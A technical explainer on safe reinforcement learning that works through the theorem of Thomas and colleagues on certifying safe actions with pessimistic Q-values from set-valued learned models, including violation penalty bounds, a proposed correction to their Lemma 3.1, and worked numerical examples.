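# Certifying that a safe action exists: pessimistic Q-values from set-valued predictions of learned dynamics

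## The problem: acting safely with a model learned from data

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to control a system, such as a robot, a car or a turbine, from the consequences of its own actions. Some of its errors can break something or hurt someone. Safe reinforcement learning is the search for methods that keep such errors rare, both during training and afterwards. In one family of methods, the agent also learns a model of the system, a function that predicts what each action will do. With a good model, the agent can predict that an action will cause a collision without having to try it.

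Learned models make mistakes, so an action they predict to be safe may not be. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2021) use a model that predicts a set of possible next states instead of a single one. They prove that if the worst case over this set is good enough, a safe action exists, even though nobody knows which prediction is right.

### States, actions and values

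A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of a control problem. It consists of a set of states $S$ (for a car, its position and speed), a set of actions $A$ (accelerate, brake, do neither), a transition function $T$, a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ puts the system into the next state $s' = T(s,a)$. "Markov" means that $s'$ depends only on the present state and action. The process is deterministic if the same action in the same state always has the same result.

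The theorem holds for deterministic processes, and Thomas and colleagues only outline an extension to stochastic ones. They remark that determinism makes safety almost trivial when the states fit in a table, presumably because trying an action once in a state shows what it will always do there. The interesting case is a continuous state space, where the agent rarely visits exactly the same state twice.

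At each step the agent receives a reward $r(s,a)$, a number between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ that measures how well the task is going. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent tries to maximise the discounted return:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$.

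A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on; $Q^*(s,a)$ is the highest such value that any policy achieves. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives in a general form with an average over random next states. In the deterministic case there is nothing to average:

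$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'), \qquad s' = T(s,a).$$

In words, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Given $T$, a program can start from any guess at the Q-values and converge on $Q^*$ by repeatedly applying the right-hand side, but an agent in a new environment doesn't have $T$.

### Violations and irrecoverable states

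Thomas and colleagues illustrate the safety problem with two cars approaching a pedestrian. The agent can press the accelerator, the brake or neither. One car has not hit the pedestrian yet, but it is so close and fast that it will do so even if it brakes at once. The other still has room to slow down.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. It needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the car can stop with 5 metres to spare. If the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the car hasn't hit them yet, but full braking only delays the collision to about 1.4 seconds from now.

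Three definitions capture the difference:

- A violation is a state that the designer has declared unacceptable, such as a collision or a fall.
- An irrecoverable state is not yet a violation, but every sequence of actions from it leads to one.
- A safe action is an action whose true next state is neither a violation nor irrecoverable.

A safe action keeps it possible to avoid every violation, but later actions can still lead to one. The driver with 30 metres left can safely coast for a tenth of a second, then keep coasting until it is too late to stop. From a recoverable state, some endless sequence of actions avoids every violation, and the first action in that sequence is safe. No action is safe from an irrecoverable state. So for any state that is not itself a violation, proving that a safe action exists is the same as proving that the state is recoverable.

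The designer can usually list the violations. Thomas and colleagues give as examples a robot that collides with itself, a car on the wrong side of the road and a patient whose blood glucose spikes. Listing these requires judging what is acceptable, but not knowing how the system moves. Irrecoverable states, however, depend on the dynamics $T$. On a wet road where the brakes work half as well, the car in the example needs 50 metres to stop, so the state "30 metres away at 20 metres per second" becomes irrecoverable even though the list of violations is unchanged. To list the irrecoverable states, the designer would need to know the dynamics that the agent is supposed to learn.

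The current reward doesn't reveal these states either. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) shows this with a simplified gas turbine. Its state consists of two numbers, fuel and "humming", a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. At each step the controller can raise fuel by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone. The new humming is twice the new fuel level times the old humming, subject to a small minimum. The reward rises with fuel and falls with humming, and a reward below −1 counts as damage. By the published equations, the reward on entering the state with fuel 0.9 and humming 5 is about 2.3. If the controller then cuts fuel at every step, the next reward is about 0.1 and the one after it about −4.7. The other choices of action also end in damage within two steps, so damage is already unavoidable in this state,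 despite the high reward.

Hans and colleagues use different names, and their definition of "safe" is stricter than the 2021 one. They call a state "supercritical" if no policy can guarantee that damage never occurs, which in a deterministic system corresponds to an irrecoverable state. A state is "critical" if the agent can escape from it but at least one available action is ruinous, and "safe" if no action is ruinous. The 2021 definition of "safe" requires only one way out. A car that can still stop, but would inevitably crash if it accelerated once more, is therefore critical by the 2008 definitions and safe by the 2021 ones.

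### Models learned from data

An agent that doesn't know $T$ can estimate it. At each step, it records the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer. A learned transition model is a function, now usually a neural network, that predicts the next state from a state and an action. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are close to the recorded next states. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a paper on learned models for quadrotor drones, describes this standard method and its main weakness, which is that training encourages accuracy over one step, while control requires predictions over a whole sequence of actions.

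To look several steps ahead, the program feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, attribute the growing inaccuracy to two errors that make each other worse. The model is imperfect, and from the second step onwards its input is also wrong. That input may even be a state that could never occur in the real system, so no training data could have included it.

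A short calculation shows how fast this can get out of hand. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in a single prediction, and suppose that the real system stretches the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step. The error after each step is then at most $L$ times the error before it, plus a fresh $\varepsilon$. After $k$ steps the total is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

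With $L = 1$, the prediction error after ten steps is at most $10\varepsilon$. With $L = 1.2$, the bound is about $26\varepsilon$ after ten steps and nearly $1{,}200\varepsilon$ after thirty. Even these bounds are optimistic, since they assume that $\varepsilon$ still holds at the states the predictions have drifted to, where there may be no data.

Measurements of recent models show the effect, though not always at its worst. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), a benchmark for such models, MoSim's error was fairly low over short horizons but grew exponentially over long ones. The error of the three other models grew less with the horizon, possibly because they lost track of the details and fell back on general regularities. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares chaining up to 16 short predictions with making a single long-range prediction of robot motion, up to two seconds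 ahead. The chain was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the single prediction was more accurate from 1.5 seconds on.

Asadi and colleagues reduce the problem by training separate functions to predict two, three or more steps ahead directly from the true starting state, so the model never takes its own wrong predictions as input. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) normalises the signals inside the network to limit how far a predicted state can move in one step, so predictions drift from the starting point at most in proportion to the number of steps. But according to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), no mitigation so far eliminates the problem. The survey also describes a danger that matters more for safety than average accuracy does. A planner searches for the action sequence with the highest predicted value,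 so it tends to find sequences that score highly only because the model is wrong about them.

To guard against such mistakes, an agent needs some indication of where they are likely. A common approach is to train an ensemble of several models on the same data, each from different random starting values. Thomas and colleagues do this, and note that the starting values and the order of the training data are enough to make the models differ. Where the models disagree, the data do not determine the answer, and practitioners treat the disagreement as uncertainty. A simple way to predict a set of possible next states is to collect the state that each member of the ensemble predicts.

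### What the theorem claims

A set-valued model returns a set of possible next states for each state and action. A program can use these sets to compute a pessimistic Q-value for each action, which assumes that the worst next state in each set occurs at every future step. As long as each set contains the true next state, an action's true value cannot be lower than its pessimistic Q-value, because the calculation has already allowed for what actually happens.

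Thomas and colleagues change the rewards so that a bound on value can show that an action is safe. After a violation, the agent receives a penalty $C$ at every step, forever. A trajectory without violations earns at least $r_{\min}$ at every step, so its return is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, which is the safety threshold. With a suitable $C$, every unsafe action has a true value below this threshold. If an action's pessimistic Q-value reaches the threshold, its true value does too, so the action must be safe. Such an action is called certified, and a state with at least one certified action is a certified state.

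This reasoning rests on three conditions. First, the penalty must be large enough to outweigh the rewards that the agent collects on the way to a crash. Second, failure must come quickly, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty towards zero. There must be a failure horizon $H^*$, the largest number of steps that can pass between entering an irrecoverable state and the violation. For the car, $H^*$ is limited by the stopping time. If the car never exceeds 20 metres per second and the agent acts ten times a second, $H^*$ is at most 25 on a dry road. A drone that has flown too far out to sea to return on its battery fits this condition less well, since it may fly for thousands more steps before it crashes.

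The remaining condition is coverage, meaning that the predicted set contains the true next state. The 2021 paper calls a model "calibrated" if this holds for every state and action. Of the three conditions, only coverage depends on the learned model, and the agent cannot simply check it because that would require knowing $T$. If a set misses the true next state, an unsafe action may still reach the threshold and be falsely certified as safe.

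Before 2021, Hans and colleagues had already proposed a Bellman equation that plans for the worst case by taking the minimum over next states, to train a backup policy that leads a system out of danger. Their equation tracks the lowest single future reward, whereas the 2021 method sums discounted rewards. They left open how to estimate errors in their learned safety function. The 2021 theorem concerns a closely related question, how to reach a sound conclusion from a model known to be inexact, and shows that this is possible if the coverage condition holds.

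When no action reaches the threshold, the outcome is a refusal, which does not prove that the state has no safe action. Suppose the agent has never driven on the road ahead, so its predicted sets allow for both dry and wet braking. At 30 metres and 20 metres per second, the worst case is a collision, so no action passes, even though the car could stop with room to spare if the road is dry. With a perfect model, whose sets contain only the true next state, failing the test would mean that an action is unsafe. The ambiguity comes from the extra states in the sets, and an agent that knows little about its surroundings needs many of them to be sure of including the true one.

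## How large the penalty for a violation must be

In their Lemma 3.1, Thomas and colleagues calculate how large the penalty $C$ must be to keep the value of every unsafe action below the safety threshold. Their bound is slightly too low, because they count one step too few before the violation.

### The modified problem

The calculation uses a modified copy of the decision process. Until a violation occurs, rewards and transitions stay as they were. A violation is absorbing, which means that the agent remains there whatever it does, and it earns $-C$ at every step:

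$$\big(\tilde r(s,a),\ \tilde T(s,a)\big) = \begin{cases} \big(r(s,a),\ T(s,a)\big) & \text{if } s \text{ is not a violation} \\ (-C,\ s) & \text{if } s \text{ is a violation.} \end{cases}$$

The total penalty for a violation is $C/(1-\gamma)$, or $100C$ if $\gamma = 0.99$. The endless loop exists only in the calculation. In the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, a violation ends the episode, and the program assigns it the value $-C/(1-\gamma)$.

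The lemma also assumes rapid failure, meaning that a single finite failure horizon $H^*$ applies to all irrecoverable states. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) adopts this assumption, and *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes it independently.

The assumption that a single $H^*$ bounds the time to failure from every irrecoverable state is stronger than it looks. Suppose a motor can hold a pole upright up to a certain angle. A pole that leans slightly further will fall, but the time it takes grows without bound as the starting angle approaches the critical one, so no single $H^*$ covers all irrecoverable states. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models with smooth dynamics in continuous time, but reply that the unbounded delays such models often predict before failure do not match the behavior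 of real systems.

### Deriving the bound

After a safe action, the agent can still avoid violations forever, so the action's value is at least the safety threshold, $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$.

For the unsafe action, the most favourable case is that the agent earns $r_{\max}$ at every step and the violation comes as late as possible. Let $n$ be the number of ordinary rewards that the agent collects before the first $-C$. The return is then at most

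$$r_{\max}(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^{n-1}) - C(\gamma^n+\gamma^{n+1}+\dots) = \frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^n) - C\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

An earlier violation only makes this worse, since it replaces some of the $r_{\max}$ terms with $-C$. The safe action is certain to have the higher value if

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^n) - C\gamma^n}{1-\gamma} < \frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ and solving for $C$ gives

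$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^n} - r_{\max}.$$

Thomas and colleagues set $n = H^*$, so their published condition is

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

The formula is easier to understand in terms of $-C$, the reward after a violation. This must be below $r_{\min}$ by more than $(r_{\max}-r_{\min})(1/\gamma^n - 1)$, so the required gap depends on the spread of the ordinary rewards and the delay. If the designer adds 1 to every ordinary reward, the required $C$ falls by 1. If it becomes negative, no penalty is needed, because the agent already loses all its later rewards when it crashes. Thomas and colleagues removed a constant bonus for staying upright from their test tasks because it would have rewarded safety implicitly.

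### The missing step

The failure horizon $H^*$ counts steps from the irrecoverable state, but the lemma compares actions, and the unsafe action comes one step earlier. Say the agent takes it in state $s_0$ and arrives in the irrecoverable state $s_1$. The violation may then come as late as $s_{H^*+1}$. By that time the agent has collected $H^*+1$ ordinary rewards, one for the unsafe action itself and $H^*$ more on the way to the violation. The correct exponent is therefore $n = H^*+1$:

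$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*+1}} - r_{\max}.$$

A calculation with three states, which is not in the original paper, shows that the extra step can reverse the result. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and let rewards range from 0 to 1. In the first state the agent has two actions. "Stay" earns 0 and changes nothing. "Go" earns 1 and leads to an irrecoverable state, where every action earns another 1 and leads to the violation. Hence $H^* = 1$, and the return from "go" is

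$$1 + 0.9 - C(0.81 + 0.729 + \dots) = 1.9 - 8.1C.$$

The published condition requires $C > 1/0.9 - 1 \approx 0.111$. $C = 0.15$ meets this condition, but the optimal policy is still to crash immediately. "Go" has a value of 0.685, while "stay" has a value of only 0.617 because the best plan after staying is to go one step later. "Go" would also pass the safety test, whose threshold is 0 here, even with a perfect model of the system. The corrected condition requires $C > 1/0.81 - 1 \approx 0.235$. At $C = 0.25$, "go" has a value of $-0.125$ and "stay" has a value of 0, so the agent stays.

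The exponent is the same in the conference proceedings and in the version that Thomas and colleagues posted in February 2022, and there seems to be no published correction. The proof is sound if $H^*$ counts steps from the unsafe action, as the horizon does in the paper's appendix on random outcomes. *Safe Value Functions* supports the corrected exponent. Its agent receives a single penalty on failure instead of $C$ at every step, and the condition for safe behaviour discounts that penalty by the failure time plus one. If $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ replace Massiani and colleagues' more detailed reward bounds, the formula gives exactly the corrected $C/(1-\gamma)$ plus $r_{\max}$. The extra $r_{\max}$ cancels the ordinary reward that the agent still receives when it fails.

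In practice the correction is small unless $H^*$ is very short or $\gamma$ is low. These are the bounds for $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards from 0 to 1:

| Failure horizon $H^*$ | Published bound on $C$ | Corrected bound on $C$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.117 |
| 25 | 0.286 | 0.299 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | about 23,200 | about 23,400 |

If a designer expects failure within ten steps, rounding the penalty up to 0.2 is enough to account for the missing step. An error in $H^*$ matters far more. If the true horizon is 100 and the designer assumes 10, the penalty is too small by a factor of about 15.

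### Penalties larger than necessary

Since nobody knows $H^*$ exactly, one option is to choose a very large penalty, which in theory does no harm. Massiani and colleagues prove that under the rapid-failure assumption, some finite penalty is enough to make the optimal policy safe, and so is any larger one. The larger penalty also leaves the values of recoverable states unchanged, because the optimal policy never incurs it from those states.

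Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can impair exploration and cause numerical problems during learning. They also leave open whether any finite penalty is enough when a neural network approximates the values, because the values of recoverable and irrecoverable states then no longer vary independently. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) varied the penalty for entering lava in a small gridworld and found that larger penalties slowed learning. In Thomas and colleagues' experiments, larger penalties reduced violations but slowed progress on the task.

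A larger penalty can also prevent the program from certifying an action. The program applies the same $C$ in the worst cases it computes, and these can include violations much later than $H^*$. Suppose the worst case for some action is a reward of 0.5 at each of the next 100 steps and then a violation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0, the action passes at $C = 0.12$, where this case is worth about 27, but fails at $C = 1$, where it is worth about $-5$. If the true failure horizon is ten steps, the smaller penalty is sufficient, so the larger one blocks the certificate unnecessarily.

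A better way to keep the penalty down is to shorten the failure horizon. Massiani and colleagues advise designers to penalise the earlier of two causally related failures. For a drone over the sea, the designer could treat having too little charge to fly home as the violation, instead of the crash. This requires knowledge of the dynamics only for battery consumption. By contrast, Du, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robot Control using Control Lyapunov Barrier Functions*, use the maximum episode length, $N$, in place of the failure horizon. Their terminal cost must exceed the largest single-step cost by a factor of $(1-\gamma^N)/\gamma^N$. For an episode of 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, that factor is about 23,000.

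The exponential growth comes from discounting. Nangue Tasse and colleagues study undiscounted problems in which every episode ends in a goal or an unsafe state. When outcomes are deterministic, their penalty is the reward range multiplied by the "diameter", the longest expected time to finish under any policy that eventually finishes, so it grows only linearly with that time. The corrected bound also becomes linear as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For rewards from 0 to 1, the total penalty $C/(1-\gamma)$ approaches $H^*+1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, it is 11.7, close to the limit of 11.

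Nangue Tasse and colleagues also let the agent estimate the penalty during training, from the highest and lowest values it has learned so far. The designer then doesn't have to guess the penalty, but the estimate may be too low until the agent has enough experience. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it computes $C$ from the smallest and largest rewards observed so far.

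### Random outcomes

If an action can have several outcomes, even the best policy may risk a violation. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to this case in an appendix. They define an action's risk as the probability of ever reaching a violation after it, if the agent then follows the policy that minimizes this probability. An action is "$p$-irrecoverable" if its risk is at least $p$, and "$p$-safe" otherwise. Rapid failure now means that after a $p$-irrecoverable action, a violation occurs within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, whatever the agent does next.

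The proof again compares a best case with a worst case. A $p$-irrecoverable action leads to a crash within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$, and at best earns $r_{\max}$ forever otherwise. If $C$ is large enough to make the return from such a crash negative, the action is worth at most

$$\frac{q\big(r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H\big) + (1-q)\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

A $p$-safe action may lead to an immediate violation with probability up to $p$ and otherwise earns at least $r_{\min}$ per step. It is worth at least

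$$\frac{-pC + (1-p)\,r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The second expression exceeds the first if

$$(q\gamma^H - p)\,C > r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p)\,r_{\min}.$$

The penalty now lowers the unsafe action's bound with weight $q\gamma^H$ and the safe action's bound with weight $p$, so raising $C$ helps only if $q\gamma^H$ is larger than $p$. But Thomas and colleagues state that $q$ is necessarily at most $p$, which makes $q\gamma^H - p$ negative for any positive $p$. They divide by this negative quantity without reversing the inequality. If $r_{\max}$ is at least 0, no penalty $C \ge 0$ satisfies the condition, because the right-hand side cannot be negative and the left-hand side cannot be positive.

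The problem is easy to miss because the published formula gives a plausible-looking threshold for $C$. With $p = q = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $H = 10$ and rewards from 0 to 1, any $C$ above about 1.47 satisfies it. At $C = 2$, however, the safe action's lower bound is $-100$, which is below the unsafe action's upper bound of about $-36$. The proof therefore no longer shows that the unsafe action is worse, although it may still be.

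The claim that $q \le p$ holds if some action has a risk of exactly $p$, because the probability of failing within $H$ steps then cannot always exceed $p$, but it does not hold for every system. In a deterministic system, all risks are 0 or 1, so $p can be tiny while $q$ is 1. With $q = 1$ and $p$ approaching 0, the formula reduces to Lemma 3.1, with the horizon counted from the action. The extension therefore works when the risks of good and bad actions are far apart.

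The repair is to build that gap into the comparison. Instead of comparing $p$-irrecoverable actions with everything below $p$, compare them only with actions whose risk is at most some $p_0$, where $p_0 < q\gamma^H$. The condition becomes

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H) - (1-p_0)\,r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H - p_0}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.01$, $q = 0.5$ and $\gamma^H = 0.904$, with rewards from 0 to 1, this requires $C$ to exceed about 1.24, roughly twelve times the deterministic bound for the same horizon. The published proof's second condition, for the case where the return from a crash is positive, requires only about 0.67 after the same change. Increasing $p_0$ to 0.4 raises the required penalty from 1.24 to about 10.5. The repaired result is also weaker than the original claim. If an action with risk at most $p_0$ is available, the optimal policy won't choose a $p$-irrecoverable one, but it may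 choose one with risk between $p_0$ and $p$.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues derive a penalty with a similar denominator, "controllability", which measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. When the agent's choices hardly affect this probability, the penalty must be very large for a small difference in risk to outweigh the task rewards.

A penalty also cannot reliably hold an agent to a chosen level of risk above zero. Massiani and colleagues give an example with two actions, one that earns nothing and is harmless, and one that earns 1 and leads to failure. Under the risk limit they set, the best policy takes the second action 10% of the time. With a penalty instead of the limit, the optimal policy always takes the second action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions has the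 same value, so maximizing value does not lead the agent to the 10% mixture.

### Worst margins instead of penalties

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, avoids the penalty by leaving out the task rewards. It starts from a safety margin $h(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in a violation. The value of a state is the smallest margin along the whole future trajectory, assuming that the agent acts to keep this as large as possible. *CrossSafe* (2026), which builds safety filters for robots, gives the corresponding Bellman equation:

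$$V(s) = \min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}, \qquad s' = T(s,a).$$

A negative value means the agent cannot avoid a violation. A minimum doesn't discount later steps, so a collision 10,000 steps away counts as much as one 10 steps away, and the method needs neither $C$ nor $H^*$. The 2008 equation of Hans and colleagues, which tracks the lowest future reward, uses the same idea.

The difficulty is that this equation can have many solutions. Take a state with margin 1 that leads only to itself. Its equation is $V = \min\{1, V\}$, which holds for every number up to 1, so a program that starts from a bad guess may never leave it. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes a remedy that Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. With the sign convention used here, it is

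$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\min\{h(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}.$$

This has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it. In the example, the solution is 1, which is the correct value. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the original worst margin.

The designer no longer sets a penalty, but for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1 must still make the margin negative enough inside a violation. In the three-state example, let the margin be 1 before the violation and $-m$ in it, again with $\gamma = 0.9$. The value of "go" is then $0.19 - 0.81m$. At $m = 0.15$ this is 0.0685, and the positive sign wrongly marks "go" as safe. At $m = 0.25$ it is $-0.0125$, which has the correct sign. The sign changes at $m \approx 0.235$, which equals the corrected bound on $C$.

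*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) combines a discounted margin with the rapid-failure assumption, and its bound on the value of irrecoverable states contains the same factor $\gamma^{H^*}$. The exponent is correct in that bound because the states are already irrecoverable. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a discounted equation that keeps the boundary at zero, and reports that its results in numerical experiments agree closely with conventional reachability calculations.

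A designer can also set all task rewards to 0 and keep only the penalty. The bound then becomes $C > 0$, so any positive penalty works, whatever the failure horizon. However, the agent then needs a second value function for its task, whereas the penalty of Thomas and colleagues allows a single function to cover both safety and the task. A long delay before failure also still matters, because it requires the values to be calculated more precisely. Massiani and colleagues tried zero rewards on a simulated satellite, with $\gamma = 0.6$ and a penalty for crashing or drifting out of radio range. Recoverable states had the value 0, and the highest value among the other states was about $-0.005$. A learned value function with errors larger than that could not reliably distinguish the two groups.

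## Computing a lower bound from sets of possible next states

The penalty keeps the true value of every unsafe action below the safety threshold, but an agent that doesn't know $T$ can only compute a lower bound on that value, called the pessimistic Q-value.

### The Bellmin operator

Let $\hat T(s,a)$ be the set of next states that the model predicts for action $a$ in state $s$. Thomas and colleagues replace the true next state in the Bellman equation with the worst state in this set, and call the resulting operator "Bellmin":

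$$\underline{\mathcal B}Q(s,a) = \tilde r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' \in \hat T(s,a)} \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward including the penalty, so it equals $-C$ in a violation. An operator is a rule that turns one set of Q-values into another. Applying this operator repeatedly until the values stop changing gives the pessimistic Q-values, $\underline Q^*$.

The maximum is inside the minimum because the agent sees the next state before it acts again. If a car may reach either a dry or a wet stretch of road, the driver can coast on the dry one and brake on the wet one, and the calculation takes the worse of these two outcomes. Reversing the order would also give a lower bound, but a looser one, because it would describe a driver who has to choose the next action before seeing the road.

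The published definition has a gap because it requires the set to contain $T(s,a)$, the next state in the original system, whereas the true values belong to the modified process, where a violation is absorbing. Suppose that in the original system, a car could hit a barrier, drive on and earn 1 at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, driving on is worth 10. A perfectly accurate model predicts this, so with $C = 1$ the operator gives the crash a value of $-1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 8$, although its value in the modified process is $-10$. An action that earns 1 and hits the barrier then has a pessimistic Q-value of 8.2, far above the threshold of 0.

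To close the gap, the set-valued model must also treat violations as absorbing, so that $\hat T(s,a) = \{s\}$ whenever $s$ is a violation. This requires no learning, because the designer's list already identifies these states. The program of Thomas and colleagues already does this in practice, since it assigns the value $-C/(1-\gamma)$ to a violation without using the model.

### Why the iteration gives a lower bound

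Suppose two guesses at the Q-values differ by at most $d$ for any state and action. The value of the best action in a state then also differs by at most $d$ between the guesses, and so does the value of the worst state in a predicted set. The operator multiplies this difference by $\gamma$ and adds the same reward to both guesses, so after one update they differ by at most $\gamma d$. This makes the operator a $\gamma$-contraction. After $k$ updates, the guesses differ by at most $\gamma^k d$.

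Every starting guess therefore leads to the same final values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 updates reduce the difference between two guesses by a factor of 100. Two different solutions cannot exist, because an update would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged. These results hold whether or not the sets contain the true next state, and nothing in the calculation shows when they miss it.

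The operator is also monotone, meaning that raising some of its input Q-values never lowers any of its outputs. This holds because taking a maximum, taking a minimum, multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding a reward all preserve order.

Coverage is the last ingredient. If the predicted set contains the true next state, the minimum over the set is at most the value of that state. So from the same guess, a Bellmin update never gives a higher result than an ordinary Bellman update $\tilde{\mathcal B}$ with the true transitions. Now start both iterations from the same guess, and suppose that after $k$ updates the pessimistic values $\underline Q_k$ are no higher than the true-model values $\tilde Q_k$. Then

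$$\underline Q_{k+1} = \underline{\mathcal B}\,\underline Q_k \;\le\; \underline{\mathcal B}\,\tilde Q_k \;\le\; \tilde{\mathcal B}\,\tilde Q_k = \tilde Q_{k+1}.$$

The first inequality follows from monotonicity and the second from coverage. Each update therefore preserves the order, which also holds in the limit, so no pessimistic Q-value exceeds the true one. A weaker assumption than coverage at every state and action would be enough, but assuming full coverage keeps the proof short.

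Most of this mathematics is older than the 2021 paper. In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the best worst-case return. *On the convex formulations of robust Markov decision processes* (2022) credits Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) with proving that the corresponding operator is a monotone contraction.

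### An example by hand

A car is on a road with good grip. Driving slowly earns a reward of 0.25, driving fast earns 1, and the car stays on the road after either action. The agent doesn't know how good the grip is, and its model may allow for a skid after driving fast. A skid earns 0 and leads to a crash at the next step, whatever the agent does.

Let $\gamma = 0.5$, so that the numbers settle quickly. Rewards range from 0 to 1 and the failure horizon is one step, so the corrected bound from the previous section requires $C > 3$. With $C = 4$, a crash is worth $-8$ and a skid is worth $0 + 0.5 \times (-8) = -4$. The safety threshold is 0. Starting with the crash at $-8$ and everything else at 0, the updates give these values:

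| Update | Fast, set {road} | Slow, set {road} | Fast, set {road, skid} | Slow, set {road} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | −1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1 | −1 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.125 | −1 | 0.5625 |
| Limit | 2 | 1.25 | −1 | 0.5 |

The two left columns are for a model that predicts only the road, and the two right columns are for a model that also predicts the skid. The extra state lowers the value of driving fast from 2 to $-1$, so the agent can no longer certify that action, even though it is safe. The value of driving slowly also falls, from 1.25 to 0.5, but the agent can still certify it. The predicted set for driving slowly hasn't changed, but its value falls because the best plan after driving slowly used to be driving fast. The model attaches no probabilities to its predictions, so adding a hundred harmless states to the set would not raise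 the value of driving fast.

After the first update, driving fast still has a value of 1, even with the skid in its set. A program that stopped there would accept the action, because the effect of the crash has not yet propagated to its value. If the initial guess is too high, only the limit is guaranteed to be a lower bound. The program can avoid this by starting from the lowest possible return, which is $-8$ here. Monotonicity then guarantees that the values never fall, so each one is a valid lower bound. In the skid example, the value of driving slowly rises from $-3.75$ to $-1.25$, $-0.25$ and $0.125$. The action passes after the fourth update, so the program can stop without waiting for convergence.

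### A new worst case at every step, or one worst model

The Bellmin operator picks the worst next state separately for every state and action. Researchers in robust decision processes call uncertainty that allows these separate choices "rectangular". Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compares it to a rectangle, where choosing one coordinate does not restrict the other.

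Each member of an ensemble is a complete model, so a program can also simulate the whole future with each member separately and take the lowest return. For the same policy, this fixed-model value is at least as high as the per-step value, because the per-step minimum includes the option of using the same member at every step.

The fixed-model bound gives a higher value but requires a stronger assumption, that one member is right everywhere. The per-step bound holds if some member predicts correctly at each point, even if it is a different member each time. Suppose a car crosses ice and then gravel. In reality it slides towards the edge on the ice, cannot steer back on the gravel, and goes over. Model A predicts the slide but wrongly predicts that the car will steer back. Model B wrongly predicts no slide but correctly predicts that a car near the edge cannot steer back on gravel. When simulated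 separately, both models keep the car on the road, so the lower of the two returns gives a false certificate. The per-step calculation includes the crash because it combines A's prediction for the ice with B's prediction for the gravel.

The Bellmin operator can also combine predictions that could never be true together. Grand-Clément describes a starting state with two actions, one leading to a state that earns 1 and the other to a state that earns 0. Both states lead back to the start. The agent doesn't know which action leads to which state, but each action's result never changes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that tries an action at random and remembers the result earns about 4.29 on average, against 4.74 for an agent that knew the better action from the beginning. The Bellmin operator gives the starting state a value of 0, because both actions' predicted sets contain the state that earns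 0 and the operator assumes that outcome every time. Pessimistic Q-values therefore don't account for what the agent could learn by trying actions.

Planning against fixed models is much harder, however. Testing one policy only requires simulating it in every model, but Grand-Clément notes that finding the best policy against the worse of just two models is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all such problems efficiently. The per-step calculation only takes a minimum over one set at a time. It also works when each set is just a list of separate predictions, like those of an ensemble, without filling in the states between them.

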